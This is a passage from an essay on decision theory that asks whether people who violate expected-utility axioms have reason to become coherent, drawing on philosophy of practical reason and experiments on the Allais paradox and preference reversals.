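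Two apples therefore seem to be worth as much to her as four, and $1 as much as $2. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to her, it is worth both one apple and two apples, so the same inconsistency affects everything she would trade for money. Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. When such an agent goes from four apples to two, she seems to have lost nothing in her own terms. She can judge that it would be better to become more coherent, or just as well that it would be better to become less so.

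But this argument depends on Transitivity. An agent who would swap either $1 or $2 for an apple has to treat the two sums alike only if her indifference is transitive. If she compares the sums directly, she will presumably prefer $2, and her three attitudes together then violate the axiom. If she feels bound by Transitivity, she already has a motive to revise them. Otherwise, nothing commits her to being indifferent between $1 and $2, and she can complain that she has lost a dollar. Grace notes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to think they are indifferent between everything, and that an agent's incoherence might affect only part of what she values.

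A commenter on Grace's post makes a similar reply using a choice of prizes:

- **A:** five lovely plates
- **B:** five lovely plates and ten ugly ones
- **C:** five plates of ordinary quality

Someone choosing among sets of plates might prefer B to A because it has more plates, C to B because its average plate is nicer, and A to C for the same reason. If a dealer charged her 25 cents for each swap, the commenter expects that after three swaps she would soon notice that she had the same plates and less money, and would stop unless she enjoyed swapping. Her preference for more money gives her a motive to notice when her preferences conflict. The commenter thinks that people gradually get into the habit of noticing such conflicts, much as traders who look for inconsistent prices make a market more consistent.

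This gives her a good motive to stop trading in circles, but like the university candidate, she can do that by refusing a swap and keeping her preferences. If she finds this too difficult and decides to change a preference, she still has to choose which one. The agent with the apples could value an apple at $1, at $2 or at something in between. She could also become coherent by ceasing to care whether she has $1 or $2. She will reject this last option because she wants what a dollar can buy, and to settle on a price she has to think about how much she likes apples. How she should change depends on her other desires, because coherence only rules out her present combination of preferences.

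Incoherence can also be wasteful even when nobody exploits it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities. It tries to expand into textiles one week and cuts everything outside its core business the next. None of the executives tries to thwart the others, but the company wastes effort that all three could have used. An agent whose valuations keep shifting has a similar motive to settle them. The motive is weaker if she can keep the inconsistent part of her values separate. Another commenter on Grace's post suggests that people may treat sacred values this way, and that these values can be incoherent without doing harm as long as people refuse to trade them for ordinary goods.

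An agent's own ends can also give her a motive not to change. With the risk function used earlier, the cautious chooser values an even chance of $3M the same as $937,500 for certain. If she satisfies Independence by training herself to take this gamble over a sure million, she loses the equivalent of $62,500, by her present preferences, every time she faces the choice. If she instead trains herself to take the 2/3 chance of $1M over the 1/3 chance of $3M, she loses about $74,000 each time. A dealer who charges her $1,000 would have to exploit her more than sixty times for every ordinary choice of this kind before either change was worth making. A dealer could charge her up to about $74,000, so she might have to reconsider if she often met one who charged that much. But someone who rarely or never meets a dealer would lose by her own standards if she obeyed the axiom.

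### Wanting to be coherent

A critic might hope that she simply wants to be coherent, as some people want a tidy desk. Violating the axioms would then frustrate one of her desires. But a desire is not the same as a rule of reasoning, and Lewis Carroll, the logician who wrote the Alice books, illustrated a version of this point in 1895. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the Tortoise accept two claims from Euclid:

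- Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise does not yet accept the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other, because it does not accept that *if* the two claims are true, the conclusion is true. Achilles asks it to accept this conditional too. It agrees, and he writes the conditional down as a third premise. The Tortoise then asks why it must accept the conclusion, now that it has accepted three premises. Achilles has to add a fourth premise, that if those three are true, the conclusion is true. Months later he is still writing, with a thousand and one steps in his notebook.

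The Tortoise lacks a readiness to draw the conclusion from the premises, and no further premise can supply it. *Constructivism and particularism* explains that recognizing a rule of inference as valid is a different mental operation from reasoning with it. If we could reason only by first consulting our knowledge of the rules, we would have premises but no way to use them.

James Dreier applied the same lesson to action in *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997). He considers roughly the rule that if you want something and believe that an action will get it for you, you ought to do the action. We can adapt his argument to the shopper, who wants groceries and believes that she has to get on her bike to get them, but isn't moved to get on it. Suppose we give her another desire, to do whatever serves her desires. Getting on her bike would serve this desire too, but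 she isn't moved to take the means to her ends, so the added desire doesn't get her onto the bike. Dreier concludes that the means-end rule has a special status. It can't get its authority from a desire, because without the rule no desire would give her a reason to do anything.

Philosophers disagree about whether this means-end rule is a norm of reason. Korsgaard, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that it cannot stand alone, because nothing can require us to take the means to our ends unless other principles determine which ends we should adopt. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, argues that no such norm exists. He holds that we should be able to reasonably expect people to follow a norm of reason, and that they should also be able to violate it, but he finds no interpretation of the rule that meets both conditions. He proposes instead that each desire for an end creates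 its own requirement to take the means. He also warns that if we accept one such norm, we seem to have no principled reason to exclude others.

Dreier's argument gives a principled reason to treat Independence differently from the means-end rule, so even if the rule binds people whatever they want, a defender of Independence can't assume that the axiom does too. A desire to take the means to your ends can't move you unless you already take the means to your ends, whereas a desire to satisfy Independence can move someone who violates it. The cautious chooser might want her preferences to satisfy the axiom, see that she would have to give up her preference for the sure million, and start trying to change it. This takes means-end reasoning, but she doesn't have to satisfy Independence already. The candidate with circular preferences could break her circle in the same way, if she prefers breaking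 it to leaving it alone.

The comparison with Carroll is closer if we ask how the cautious chooser deals with chances in general. She needs a way to choose based on what she wants and how likely each action is to bring it about, and adding a desire does not give her one. Suppose that choosing as the axiom requires is worth $100,000 to her. This outweighs the $62,500, so she takes the even chance of $3M. But she still weighed the chances as she always has, with one more benefit on the side of the gamble. She now acts like someone who satisfies Independence, but she has kept the attitude to risk that made her violate it. If the desire had been worth only $50,000, she would have kept the sure million.

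So a desire cannot replace a way of weighing chances, but this point supports Buchak's rule as much as it supports expected utility theory. Rhoda acts on her desires, takes the means to her ends and can always decide what to do. Carroll and Dreier give a reason to think that every agent needs *some* rule for choosing under risk, but Independence needs a separate argument, and appealing to a desire for coherence will persuade only people who have that desire.

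Some people do not want to make their values systematic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares doing so to drawing a curve through a set of points, and imagines someone who wants no curve and prefers to rely on common sense and his gut. One objection is that a slaveholder could have said the same, and would never have corrected his views. Carlsmith replies that this assumes that the slaveholder's policy is wrong and that making it more systematic would reveal the mistake. People who think that values depend on our own attitudes have not yet explained either claim. The objection also has less force against the cautious chooser, because a slaveholder's preferences could satisfy all four axioms.

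### Whether an incoherent agent can act

A bolder reply to someone who does not want to be coherent is that she must already be mostly coherent to want anything at all. Donald Davidson, who had co-written the 1955 paper on the university candidate, came to think that we can make sense of a person as having beliefs and desires only if most of them fit together. He compared this to measuring length. We can assign lengths to objects only if "longer than" is generally transitive, and if someone's supposed preferences were cyclic throughout, we would have no reason to call them preferences. Christine Korsgaard similarly thinks that to act is to make oneself into a unified agent, so a person whose movements came from a jumble of conflicting impulses would not really be acting.

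This kind of view, called *constitutivism*, derives the rules of practical rationality, and sometimes of morality, from what it takes to be an agent. On this view, someone who systematically ignores the rules of rationality is not acting, just as someone who systematically ignores the rules of chess is not playing chess. If that is right, "so what?" is a strange reply, because only a largely coherent agent can make it.

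Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects that this leaves open why anyone should be an agent. If someone does not care about chess, it is no use telling her that her move is illegal. She needs a reason to play, and the rules of chess cannot provide it. Enoch imagines a *shmagent*, who is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. Told that her movements do not count as actions, she answers that she is content with shmactions. To persuade her, we would need to give her a reason to be an agent, and we could not find this reason in the nature of agency.

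Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency is unlike chess in two ways. First, we take up every other activity as agents, and we also act as agents when we move from one activity to another. Second, we exercise agency when we step back to ask whether an activity is worthwhile, even if that activity is agency itself. A chess player can stop playing to consider whether to go on, but someone who wonders whether to go on being an agent is looking for reasons, which is part of what agents do. Even a person considering suicide is deciding as an agent whether to stop being one. The shmagent therefore faces a dilemma. If she is arguing with us, she is already an agent, and if she really is indifferent to reasons, her words are no more of a challenge than those of a parrot taught to recite them.

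Enoch anticipates this reply and suggests that the shmagent might take part in agency under protest, without accepting its aims as her own. Someone forced to play chess at gunpoint, for example, can make all the right moves without trying to win. Ferrero answers that such a player is only pretending to play chess, and that pretending is something she does intentionally, for a reason. Anyone who pretended to be an agent would also be acting intentionally, for a reason, and so would be an agent.

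Ferrero admits that this disarms the sceptic without proving her wrong. It shows that nobody can coherently argue from outside agency, but not that agency's rules are correct. Others think that constitutivists need not rely on inescapability. Paakkunainen argues in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Silverstein also thinks, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), that philosophers have overestimated Enoch's objection, because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's central norm comes from.

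For the axioms, however, how much coherence agency requires matters more than whether we can escape agency. Ferrero does not try to derive particular rules. His defence needs only a very general idea of an agent, as someone who can guide her conduct by what she takes to be reasons, and can ask for and give them. By this standard, the cautious chooser is plainly an agent, since she gives a reason for each choice. The graduate who cannot rank two careers has spent months weighing reasons, and the safety-first agent follows her plans more strictly than most of us do. All three act, so breaking Independence, Completeness or Continuity does not prevent a person from acting.

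Cyclic preferences come closer to doing so. If the university candidate's cycle is vicious, she cannot choose rationally among all three contracts. But she can still choose between any two of them and make unrelated decisions, such as what to have for lunch. Davidson's argument allows for this because it requires only that her attitudes mostly fit together. We can recognize the cycle in her preferences only because the rest of her behaviour makes sense. She wants a higher salary and a better title, and she understands the offers. The argument gives her no reason to become completely coherent if she is already mostly coherent.

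If a constitutivist raised the standard for agency to full obedience to the axioms, hardly anyone would be an agent, since most people's preferences seem to violate the axioms somewhere. No agent could violate an axiom, so the critic could no longer accuse the cautious chooser of doing so irrationally. As Ferrero notes, constitutivists have to explain how someone can fall short of agency's standards and still be an agent whom we can criticize. One way is to require only that agents *aim* at meeting the standards, as a bad chess player aims at checkmate. But the cautious chooser has considered Independence and does not accept it, so she is not aiming to satisfy it.

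### Deliberating from what she already wants

The other approach is to ask what she would come to want if she thought carefully, starting from the motives she has. Bernard Williams developed this idea in *Internal and external reasons*, arguing that a person has a reason to do something only if it is suitably related to what he called her *subjective motivational set*. Besides ordinary desires, this set can include loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to value things, none of which has to be selfish.

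Whether an agent has a reason to act depends on more than whether the action would satisfy one of her present desires. Williams says that a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. People can also have reasons they don't know about, because deliberation can reveal new ones. It may show someone the most convenient or pleasant way to get what she wants, how to fit several aims into one day, or what would count as an entertaining evening. It may also involve imagining an outcome more vividly, which can create or destroy a desire.

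Williams contrasts this with the claim that someone has a reason to act whatever her motives are. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of deliberation from his existing motives would lead him to enlist. His family may still claim that he has a reason to enlist. Williams thinks such claims are false or confused. We may call a person selfish, cruel or imprudent for ignoring a reason we say she has, but if nothing in her motives supports that reason, accusing her of irrationality is "bluff".

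The critic of the cautious chooser may be bluffing in this way. He tells her that she has a reason to satisfy Independence, and when she asks what that has to do with anything she cares about, he repeats that she is irrational. But he might believe that she cares about coherence more than she admits. Williams describes a similar case, in which we tell someone that he has a reason to take his medicine although he denies any interest in his health. We may be assuming that at some level he must want to be well. This is a claim about his motives and could be false, as could the claim that everyone, at some level, wants to satisfy the axioms.

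Deliberation could give some violators a reason to change. Suppose the cautious chooser believes her preferences will never cost her anything. When she learns about the dealer and his $1,000 fee, she may decide guarantees are not worth it. Or suppose she likes the sure million because she vaguely imagines that the money on the other tickets would protect her if she drew a bad one. That belief is false, like the belief about the petrol, so a preference that depends on it gives her no reason to act. But if she knows all this and still cares about the spread of results, she has no factual mistake to correct.

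A critic might answer that the cautious chooser's deliberation is not *sound* unless it leaves her with preferences that satisfy the axioms. On this definition, everyone has a reason to satisfy them, whatever their motives. But the chooser was asking why good reasoning must end that way, and the definition assumes that it must. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* sets aside whether external reasons exist and asks whether Williams's theory fails on its own terms because it relies on the notion of a rationally sound route of deliberation.

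Williams does build one requirement into everyone's deliberation, by discounting desires that depend on false beliefs. He later defended this by arguing that anyone who deliberates has an interest in being correctly informed. The critic would have trouble defending the axioms in the same way. True beliefs help people get almost anything they might want, but satisfying Independence does not help the cautious chooser get what she wants when she faces a sure million and no dealer. By her present preferences, it costs her the equivalent of $62,500.

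Some philosophers would add that sound deliberation includes organizing one's desires into a systematic and justifiable whole. Hills argues in *Why Prefer a System of Desires* that rational deliberation does not require this. Even if it did, the cautious chooser's preferences might meet the requirement, because Buchak's theory organizes them systematically. The graduate can also appeal to Williams, who thinks that deliberation includes considering which of our conflicting desires matters most to us, but denies that this requires a single commodity that each desire supplies in some amount. She can therefore weigh law against music as carefully as anyone could ask and still not rank them.

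Williams thinks sound deliberation is partly imaginative, and he sees no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. One person with the cautious chooser's preferences might picture the die after it has landed, find that the risks she has already escaped no longer matter to her, and lose her attachment to guarantees. Another might picture going home with nothing after turning down a million, and become more attached to guarantees. If neither has made a mistake, the first has a reason to change her preferences that the second lacks.

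## Whether people who violate the axioms change their choices when shown them

Leonard Savage made the Allais choices when Allais put the questions to him at a conference in Paris in May 1952. The theory Savage was developing implies that nobody should choose as he did, and after thinking it over he changed one of his choices. He explained why in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and psychologists and economists have since studied whether other people react the same way.

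### Savage's table

The arrangement of the Allais choices by numbered tickets is Savage's. In his version, the prizes were half those in the earlier example:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2.5M | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2.5M | nothing |

Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Looking at the table, he set aside tickets 12 to 100 and asked what he would want if he drew one of the other eleven. For those tickets, both pairs offer the same choice between a certain $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2.5M. He preferred the certain $500,000, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 but now preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

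Savage admitted that his old answers still attracted him, but he thought he had corrected an error. He wrote that preferences are subjective, so in one sense they cannot be wrong, but they can be wrong "in a different, more subtle sense". He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because it would only raise the price to $2,228.41. The man then realizes that he would never spend $93.85 on a radio if he already owned the car.

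The man with the car corrects himself using his own view of what a radio is worth. Savage also relied on a view he already held, that a choice should not depend on the prizes for tickets that pay the same either way. The cautious chooser does not hold this view, so she will not find a mistake however long she studies the table. The table also did not determine which answer Savage should change. If he had preferred ten chances in eleven of $2.5M, he would have kept Gamble 4 and given up Gamble 1.

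### A test of irrationality

The economist Itzhak Gilboa and his co-authors use revisions like Savage's to define irrationality: someone's behaviour is irrational for her if she would want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes Gilboa's proposal for applying this definition to the axioms, in which researchers make people aware of an axiom they have violated and let them choose again. People who revise their choices regard the original ones as irrational. If they stand by their choices instead, they regard them as rational, which suggests that expected utility theory may not be an adequate standard.

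By this test, someone who understands the analysis and still answers "so what?" is not irrational. Anyone who fails the test wants to change, so being irrational always comes with a motive to change. But a critic who adopts the test has to give up the claim that violating an axiom is irrational for everyone, since the Allais choices were irrational for Savage but may be rational for someone else. Worsnip's test for incoherence also depends on whether people would revise their attitudes once they were aware of them, but he applies it to kinds of attitudes, so his verdict does not vary from person to person in this way.

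One objection is that the test makes rationality depend on how clever or stubborn someone is. A person who cannot follow Savage's table will see nothing to change, and so will pass. Gilboa himself describes someone who keeps making the Allais choices only because he has not understood the explanation. A person who hates to admit mistakes may also pass, while someone who gives way to any confident lecturer will fail whatever her preferences are. We could count only the reactions of people who understand the argument and feel no pressure. But then we have to say what understanding the argument involves, and if it involves accepting the axiom, we would be assuming what the test was meant to establish.

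Mongin (2017) recommends an approach that deals with part of this problem. In the 1970s, several followers of Allais asked their subjects why they chose as they did, and drew conclusions about rationality from the answers. Researchers can use such answers to identify people who reason well, without first assuming that they must obey the axiom, and then see which rules those people accept.

In *What are axiomatizations good for?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) describe axioms as a form of rhetoric, meaning reasoning that truly convinces a person and that she might later use herself. This suggests a way to distinguish persuasion from giving in, since someone who changes her answer to please an experimenter would probably not repeat the argument to a friend.

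### Arguing with people

In 1952 Savage and Milton Friedman argued that the axioms are so appealing that people would violate them only by mistake. The economist Chris Starmer later replied that finding an axiom appealing is different from acting on it, and that we need evidence about how the two are connected.

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people problems that tempted them to violate several axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, include his work among the experiments in which people often revised their choices to fit the axioms. But when people revise their choices after talking with an expert, it is hard to tell whether they were persuaded or deferred to the expert. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, add that these early experiments had small samples and weak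 rewards or none.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky got a different result in "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974). They gave 29 people a version of the Allais choices with imaginary money. People who violated the axiom then read Savage's argument for obeying it, and people who obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it. When they chose again, violating the axiom was still the most common pattern.

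Almost fifty years later, economists at the University of Osnabrück repeated the experiment online with 147 people and real prizes. Each person chose between a safer and a riskier lottery in two problems. As in Savage's table, most of the tickets paid the same whichever lottery she chose. After seeing the argument against her answers, she chose again:

| First answers | People | Argument they read | Switched sides |
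|---|---|---|---|
| Violated the axiom | 60 | Savage's | 32 (53%) |
| Obeyed the axiom | 87 | Allais's | 33 (38%) |

Sixty people violated the axiom before reading an argument and 61 did afterwards, but the pattern of violations changed. At first, the violators were about evenly split between taking the safe option only in the first problem, as Allais recommends, and taking it only in the second. Afterwards, 50 followed Allais's pattern and 11 followed the reverse. The experimenters knew of no argument for the reverse pattern, and most of the people who had started with it gave it up.

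They concluded that Allais was right and that violating the axiom can be reasonable. This goes a little too far, since Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers than Allais's did. The number of people violating the axiom stayed the same because more people read Allais's argument. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to defend the axiom with Gilboa's test. If changing one's choices after reading an argument shows that the earlier choices were irrational, then the 31 people who switched to Allais's pattern after reading his argument were irrational when they obeyed the axiom.

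### Choosing a rule first

People in the Osnabrück experiment heard about the axiom only after they had made their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck reversed the order with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They first explained a series of rules, using coloured circles to stand for unspecified lotteries with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, a participant could let it choose for her or choose for herself, and her decision could affect her earnings. She then chose between actual lotteries, selected because people tend to violate the rules when choosing between them. Finally, she saw each conflict between her choices and a rule she had selected. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

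Besides transitivity and independence, there were four other rules:

- **Dominance:** take the lottery that gives a better chance of reaching any given sum.
- **Branch independence:** if two lotteries share a prize with the same probability, replacing it in both with another prize should not change which you choose. The Allais choices violate this rule.
- **Irrelevant alternatives:** if you choose a lottery from three, choose it again when one of the others is removed. Sen's dinner guest violates this rule when she is polite about the last apple.
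- **Consistency:** choose the same way whenever you face the same two lotteries.

Most people wanted every rule, but those who wanted a rule were no less likely to violate it. They violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who preferred to choose for themselves, a difference that could be due to chance. The last three columns below show what people did about violations of rules they had wanted, as percentages of those violations. In the few remaining cases, people did something else.

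| Rule | People who wanted it | Violations | Changed choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

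Across all six rules, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and dropped the rule in only 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the axioms can be mistakes by people's own standards, though they do not claim that all violations are. For independence, the axiom that the cautious chooser violates, people most often left the conflict alone, keeping both the rule and the choices that violated it. They may not have seen the conflict, may not have cared about it, or may have been tired of revising. Fatigue probably played some part. In a version of the experiment where turning down a rule cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

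Herweg and colleagues suspected that this procedure made the axioms look better than they are. Nielsen and Rehbeck had also offered people the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule to choose C over A if you prefer A to B and B to C. Transitivity looks very sensible next to a rule like that. People who had rejected an axiom from the start also never got a chance to reconsider their violations of it, so the results left out some of the people most likely to object.

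Herweg and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment with 237 people in Bonn, without the opposite rules. They called the rules "choice assistants", and let each person review all her decisions about a rule together, whether or not she had wanted the rule or violated it. This time 83% initially wanted dominance and 68% wanted transitivity, but only 40% wanted branch independence. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person finally accepted the rule and changed her choices to fit it, and as intentional if she finally rejected the rule and still violated it. About a quarter of the cases were clear violations of one of these two kinds, and 70% of these were intentional.

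"Intentional" may be too strong a word for some of these violations. A person who turns down a choice assistant may agree with its advice but prefer to choose for herself, and she may keep her old answers because she can't be bothered to change them. But Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures have the opposite weakness, because they count a revised choice as a corrected mistake even if the person had little reason to question the rule. The share of violations that people regard as mistakes therefore depends a good deal on whether we first ask them to approve a general rule, and on what we present alongside it.

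### Pressure to agree

People in an experiment may also change their answers because they think the experimenter wants them to. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) tried to measure this with 596 Cornell University students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The students saw the same choice in different forms, for instance once as a lottery over lotteries and once as a single lottery with the same final chances. If a student's answers differed, the researchers showed her both and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both questions or differently. She could then change either answer, both or neither.

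About half the time, the researchers instead showed a student two answers that already agreed. The 237 students who came back for a second session a few weeks later revised 46% of their inconsistent answers but only 2% of their consistent ones, so they were not just changing answers whenever someone invited them to. By the end of the second session, inconsistencies had fallen from 22% of the possible cases to 8%, and cycles like the university candidate's from 38% to 5%.

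These changes are large, but people may have felt pressured to make them. Someone who sees her two different answers side by side and is asked whether the difference makes sense can guess what a sensible person is supposed to say. If her answers already agree, she has no inconsistency to be embarrassed about. Benjamin and colleagues accept that any procedure that helps people understand their violations will have this problem.

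Nielsen and Rehbeck used their opposite rules to look for the same kind of pressure. In the laboratory, only about 10% of people wanted an opposite rule, so people do not accept just anything an experimenter offers them. The results for independence were less reassuring when they repeated that part online with 500 people. When people chose independence as a rule and then violated it, they changed their lottery choices to fit it in 31% of cases, the same rate as for people who chose and then violated its opposite. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people who chose the opposite rule tended to understand the instructions less well. Still, if people change their choices to fit a senseless rule as often as they do to fit independence, the fact that they do so gives little support to independence.

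The online experiment also included a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People who did worse than average on the puzzles changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the rule, while people who did better than average did both about equally often. If it took careful thought to see why independence is right, we would expect careful thinkers to favour it more than others. This is only a correlation, but it does not suggest that people who reject the axiom have failed to think.

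### Which axiom

People defend some violations more readily than others. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one axiom at a time and found only two axioms, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, for which people were reliably more willing to revise their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite. They confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives in a new experiment with 451 people, though the effects were smaller. The lack of a clear difference for consistency means little, because people who had chosen its opposite violated that opposite only seven times.

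Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognize violations of more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. Dominance seems to be an example, because people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment often left their violations of it unchanged even though it was the most popular rule. They are unlikely to have considered and rejected the idea of taking better chances of more money.

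There is also some evidence that people really disagree with independence. Benjamin and colleagues split the axiom into six simpler principles so that people could easily see what each one required. After several rounds of reconsideration, violations became less common overall, but people were no more inclined to follow the principle that what might have happened instead should make no difference. The cautious chooser and her critic disagree about nearly the same question, since she cares about risks that did not come about and he thinks she should ignore them.

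Some people may keep an apparently irrational choice because they care about something the experimenter has left out. In one of the problems that Herweg and colleagues used, the computer draws a number that decides what both lotteries would pay:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | nothing | €30 | €9 | nothing |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | nothing | €30 |

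Each lottery gives a 20% chance of €30. A also gives a 42% chance of €9, whereas B gives only a 38% chance, so dominance requires people to choose A. But if the number falls in the last column, someone who chose A gets nothing and knows that B would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with prizes of £10 and £3, 42% of 90 people chose B.

Someone who chooses B to avoid that regret need not reject dominance, because A no longer has the better chances once regret counts as part of the outcome. So some of the violations that Herweg and colleagues call intentional may come from people who would accept the axiom if the outcomes included everything they care about. Regret is unlikely to explain all of them, though. The researchers showed the lotteries to some people in a table like this one and to others as two separate lists, which make the missed prize harder to see, and found no systematic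 difference in what people did.

### What persuasion can show

When someone changes her preferences because she finds that an axiom describes how she wants to choose, her critic has answered her "so what?". In Williams's terms, she has reached the axiom by deliberating from motives she already had. Savage did this, and some of the people in these experiments probably did too. But most of the experiments lasted a single session, so they cannot show whether people would use the argument on their own next time. Benjamin and colleagues brought students back, but they also confronted them with their inconsistencies again.

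Savage's change of mind gives the cautious chooser a reason to look at his table, because it persuaded an intelligent person who shared her first reaction. It does not give her a reason to accept his conclusion if she has looked and still disagrees. Her critic's case would not be much stronger if most people agreed with Savage, and people's refusal to change a common choice does not show that the choice is correct. The psychologist Jonathan Baron thinks that standards of good choice should come from philosophical argument alone, because standards based on what people accept could not be used to identify people's biases.

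For the same reason, the number of people who persist does not vindicate the cautious chooser. Many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects persisted in violating dominance, but that is no reason to think that worse chances of winning money are as good as better ones. The reasons people give are more informative than their number. If someone can explain Savage's argument and say which step she rejects, her critic can no longer claim that she has overlooked something and has to defend that step.

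All of these experiments required people to choose one of the lotteries in each problem, so someone with a preferential gap, like the graduate who cannot rank two careers, had no way to report it. Nielsen and Rehbeck could not detect even indifference, and Benjamin and colleagues assumed Completeness and Continuity without testing them. We therefore do not know how many people would want to fill their preferential gaps, or give up an absolute priority, if someone showed them that they were violating an axiom.

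## Whether losses, competition or training push agents toward coherence

An agent who has heard every argument for an axiom and still rejects it may end up obeying it. She may keep losing money until she changes her habits, or go out of business and be replaced by people with different preferences. If she is an artificial system, her developers may train the violation out of her. These are claims about causes, and they could be true even if she has no reason to change. A school that punished children for writing with their left hands would produce right-handed writers without showing that anything was wrong with left-handedness. Someone might also be irrational all her life without suffering for it, because nobody around her exploits or punishes her irrationality.

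### People who lose money to a dealer

Experimenters have mostly looked for such losses in *preference reversals*, where people choose one bet but put a higher price on another. Lichtenstein and Slovic used these two bets in 1971:

- **Safe bet:** a 35/36 chance of winning $4, and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- **Long shot:** an 11/36 chance of winning $16, and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

Each bet pays about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the safe bet but ask a higher price for the long shot. Suppose someone prefers the safe bet but asks $3 for it and $5 for the long shot, and is indifferent between each bet and its price. Her preferences violate Transitivity, which requires her to prefer the long shot because she values it at $5 and the safe bet at only $3.

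Someone shows a preference reversal if she chooses a safe bet over a long shot but puts a higher price on the long shot. A dealer can sell her the long shot for $5, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $3, leaving her with no bet and $2 less. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, exploited participants' reversals in this way. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, report that the number of reversals fell from 39 to 5 after at most two of these transactions. In a group with no limit on transactions, the number fell from 55 to 1 after three.

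Arkes and colleagues found three other experiments of this kind. In one, the rate of reversals started at 33%, halved after three rounds and was below 5% after nine. In another, reversals disappeared in all but 2 of 54 participants after three rounds. In the third, reversals were already rare and did not become rarer, but each one cost people 39% less on average.

So losses can quickly make people more coherent, but the results without a dealer are more mixed. In one experiment, reversals became much less common over five rounds of an auction, but in another they did not decline over six rounds with real money. In a third, market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common, in which people choose the long shot but put a higher price on the safe bet.

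There is little evidence from outside the laboratory that incoherence harms people. Arkes and colleagues searched the literature on money pumps and transitivity and found 107 articles, none of which showed a person being repeatedly exploited because of cyclic choices. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related effects, only the four above tested whether these effects left people worse off. They also asked about 1,000 specialists on a mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look, a study in which people divided imaginary money among bets in a way that violated the laws of probability.

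Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence of harm from incoherence is not evidence that it is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test for, or may have found none and been unable to publish. Their searches also provide little evidence about the cautious chooser, because they used "independence" to mean the rule that Sen's dinner guest breaks when she leaves the last apple, which is different from the independence axiom.

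### When a market punishes a violator

A dealer can exploit someone in a market as the dean exploited the university candidate only if he finds her, learns her preferences and offers her the right trades in the right order. She also has to keep accepting, and the profit has to be worth his effort. Competition can expose her to such dealers, but it can also protect her, because many dealers competing for her business will undercut one another until the fee for each swap barely covers its cost.

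These conditions are easiest to meet where people trade similar things often, for large sums, and soon learn how they did. If a bond trader quotes inconsistent prices, her rivals will trade against her within minutes. People rarely choose a career or a box of Christmas ornaments, and no dealer is waiting to exploit inconsistencies in those choices. Even in markets, a few traders can make prices consistent by profiting from the inconsistencies, while everyone else stays as incoherent as before.

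People can also lose money without being incoherent. When a reviewer suggested that analysts constantly profit from other people's incoherence, Arkes and colleagues replied that stock returns vary with the weather. Traders whose mood changes with the weather may lose money by acting on that mood, but they do not obviously violate any rule of coherence.

### Competition on results

Competition can also drive out people who do badly, even if no one exploits them. This would favour coherence if coherent people did better, but one study seems to show that they do worse. Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010), in *Inconsistency Pays?*, gave 881 people in Canada 40 choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and 32 choices involving risk. They classed 758 people as inconsistent about time, because the return they wanted for waiting a month or a year depended on when the wait began. They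 classed 553 people as violating expected utility theory.

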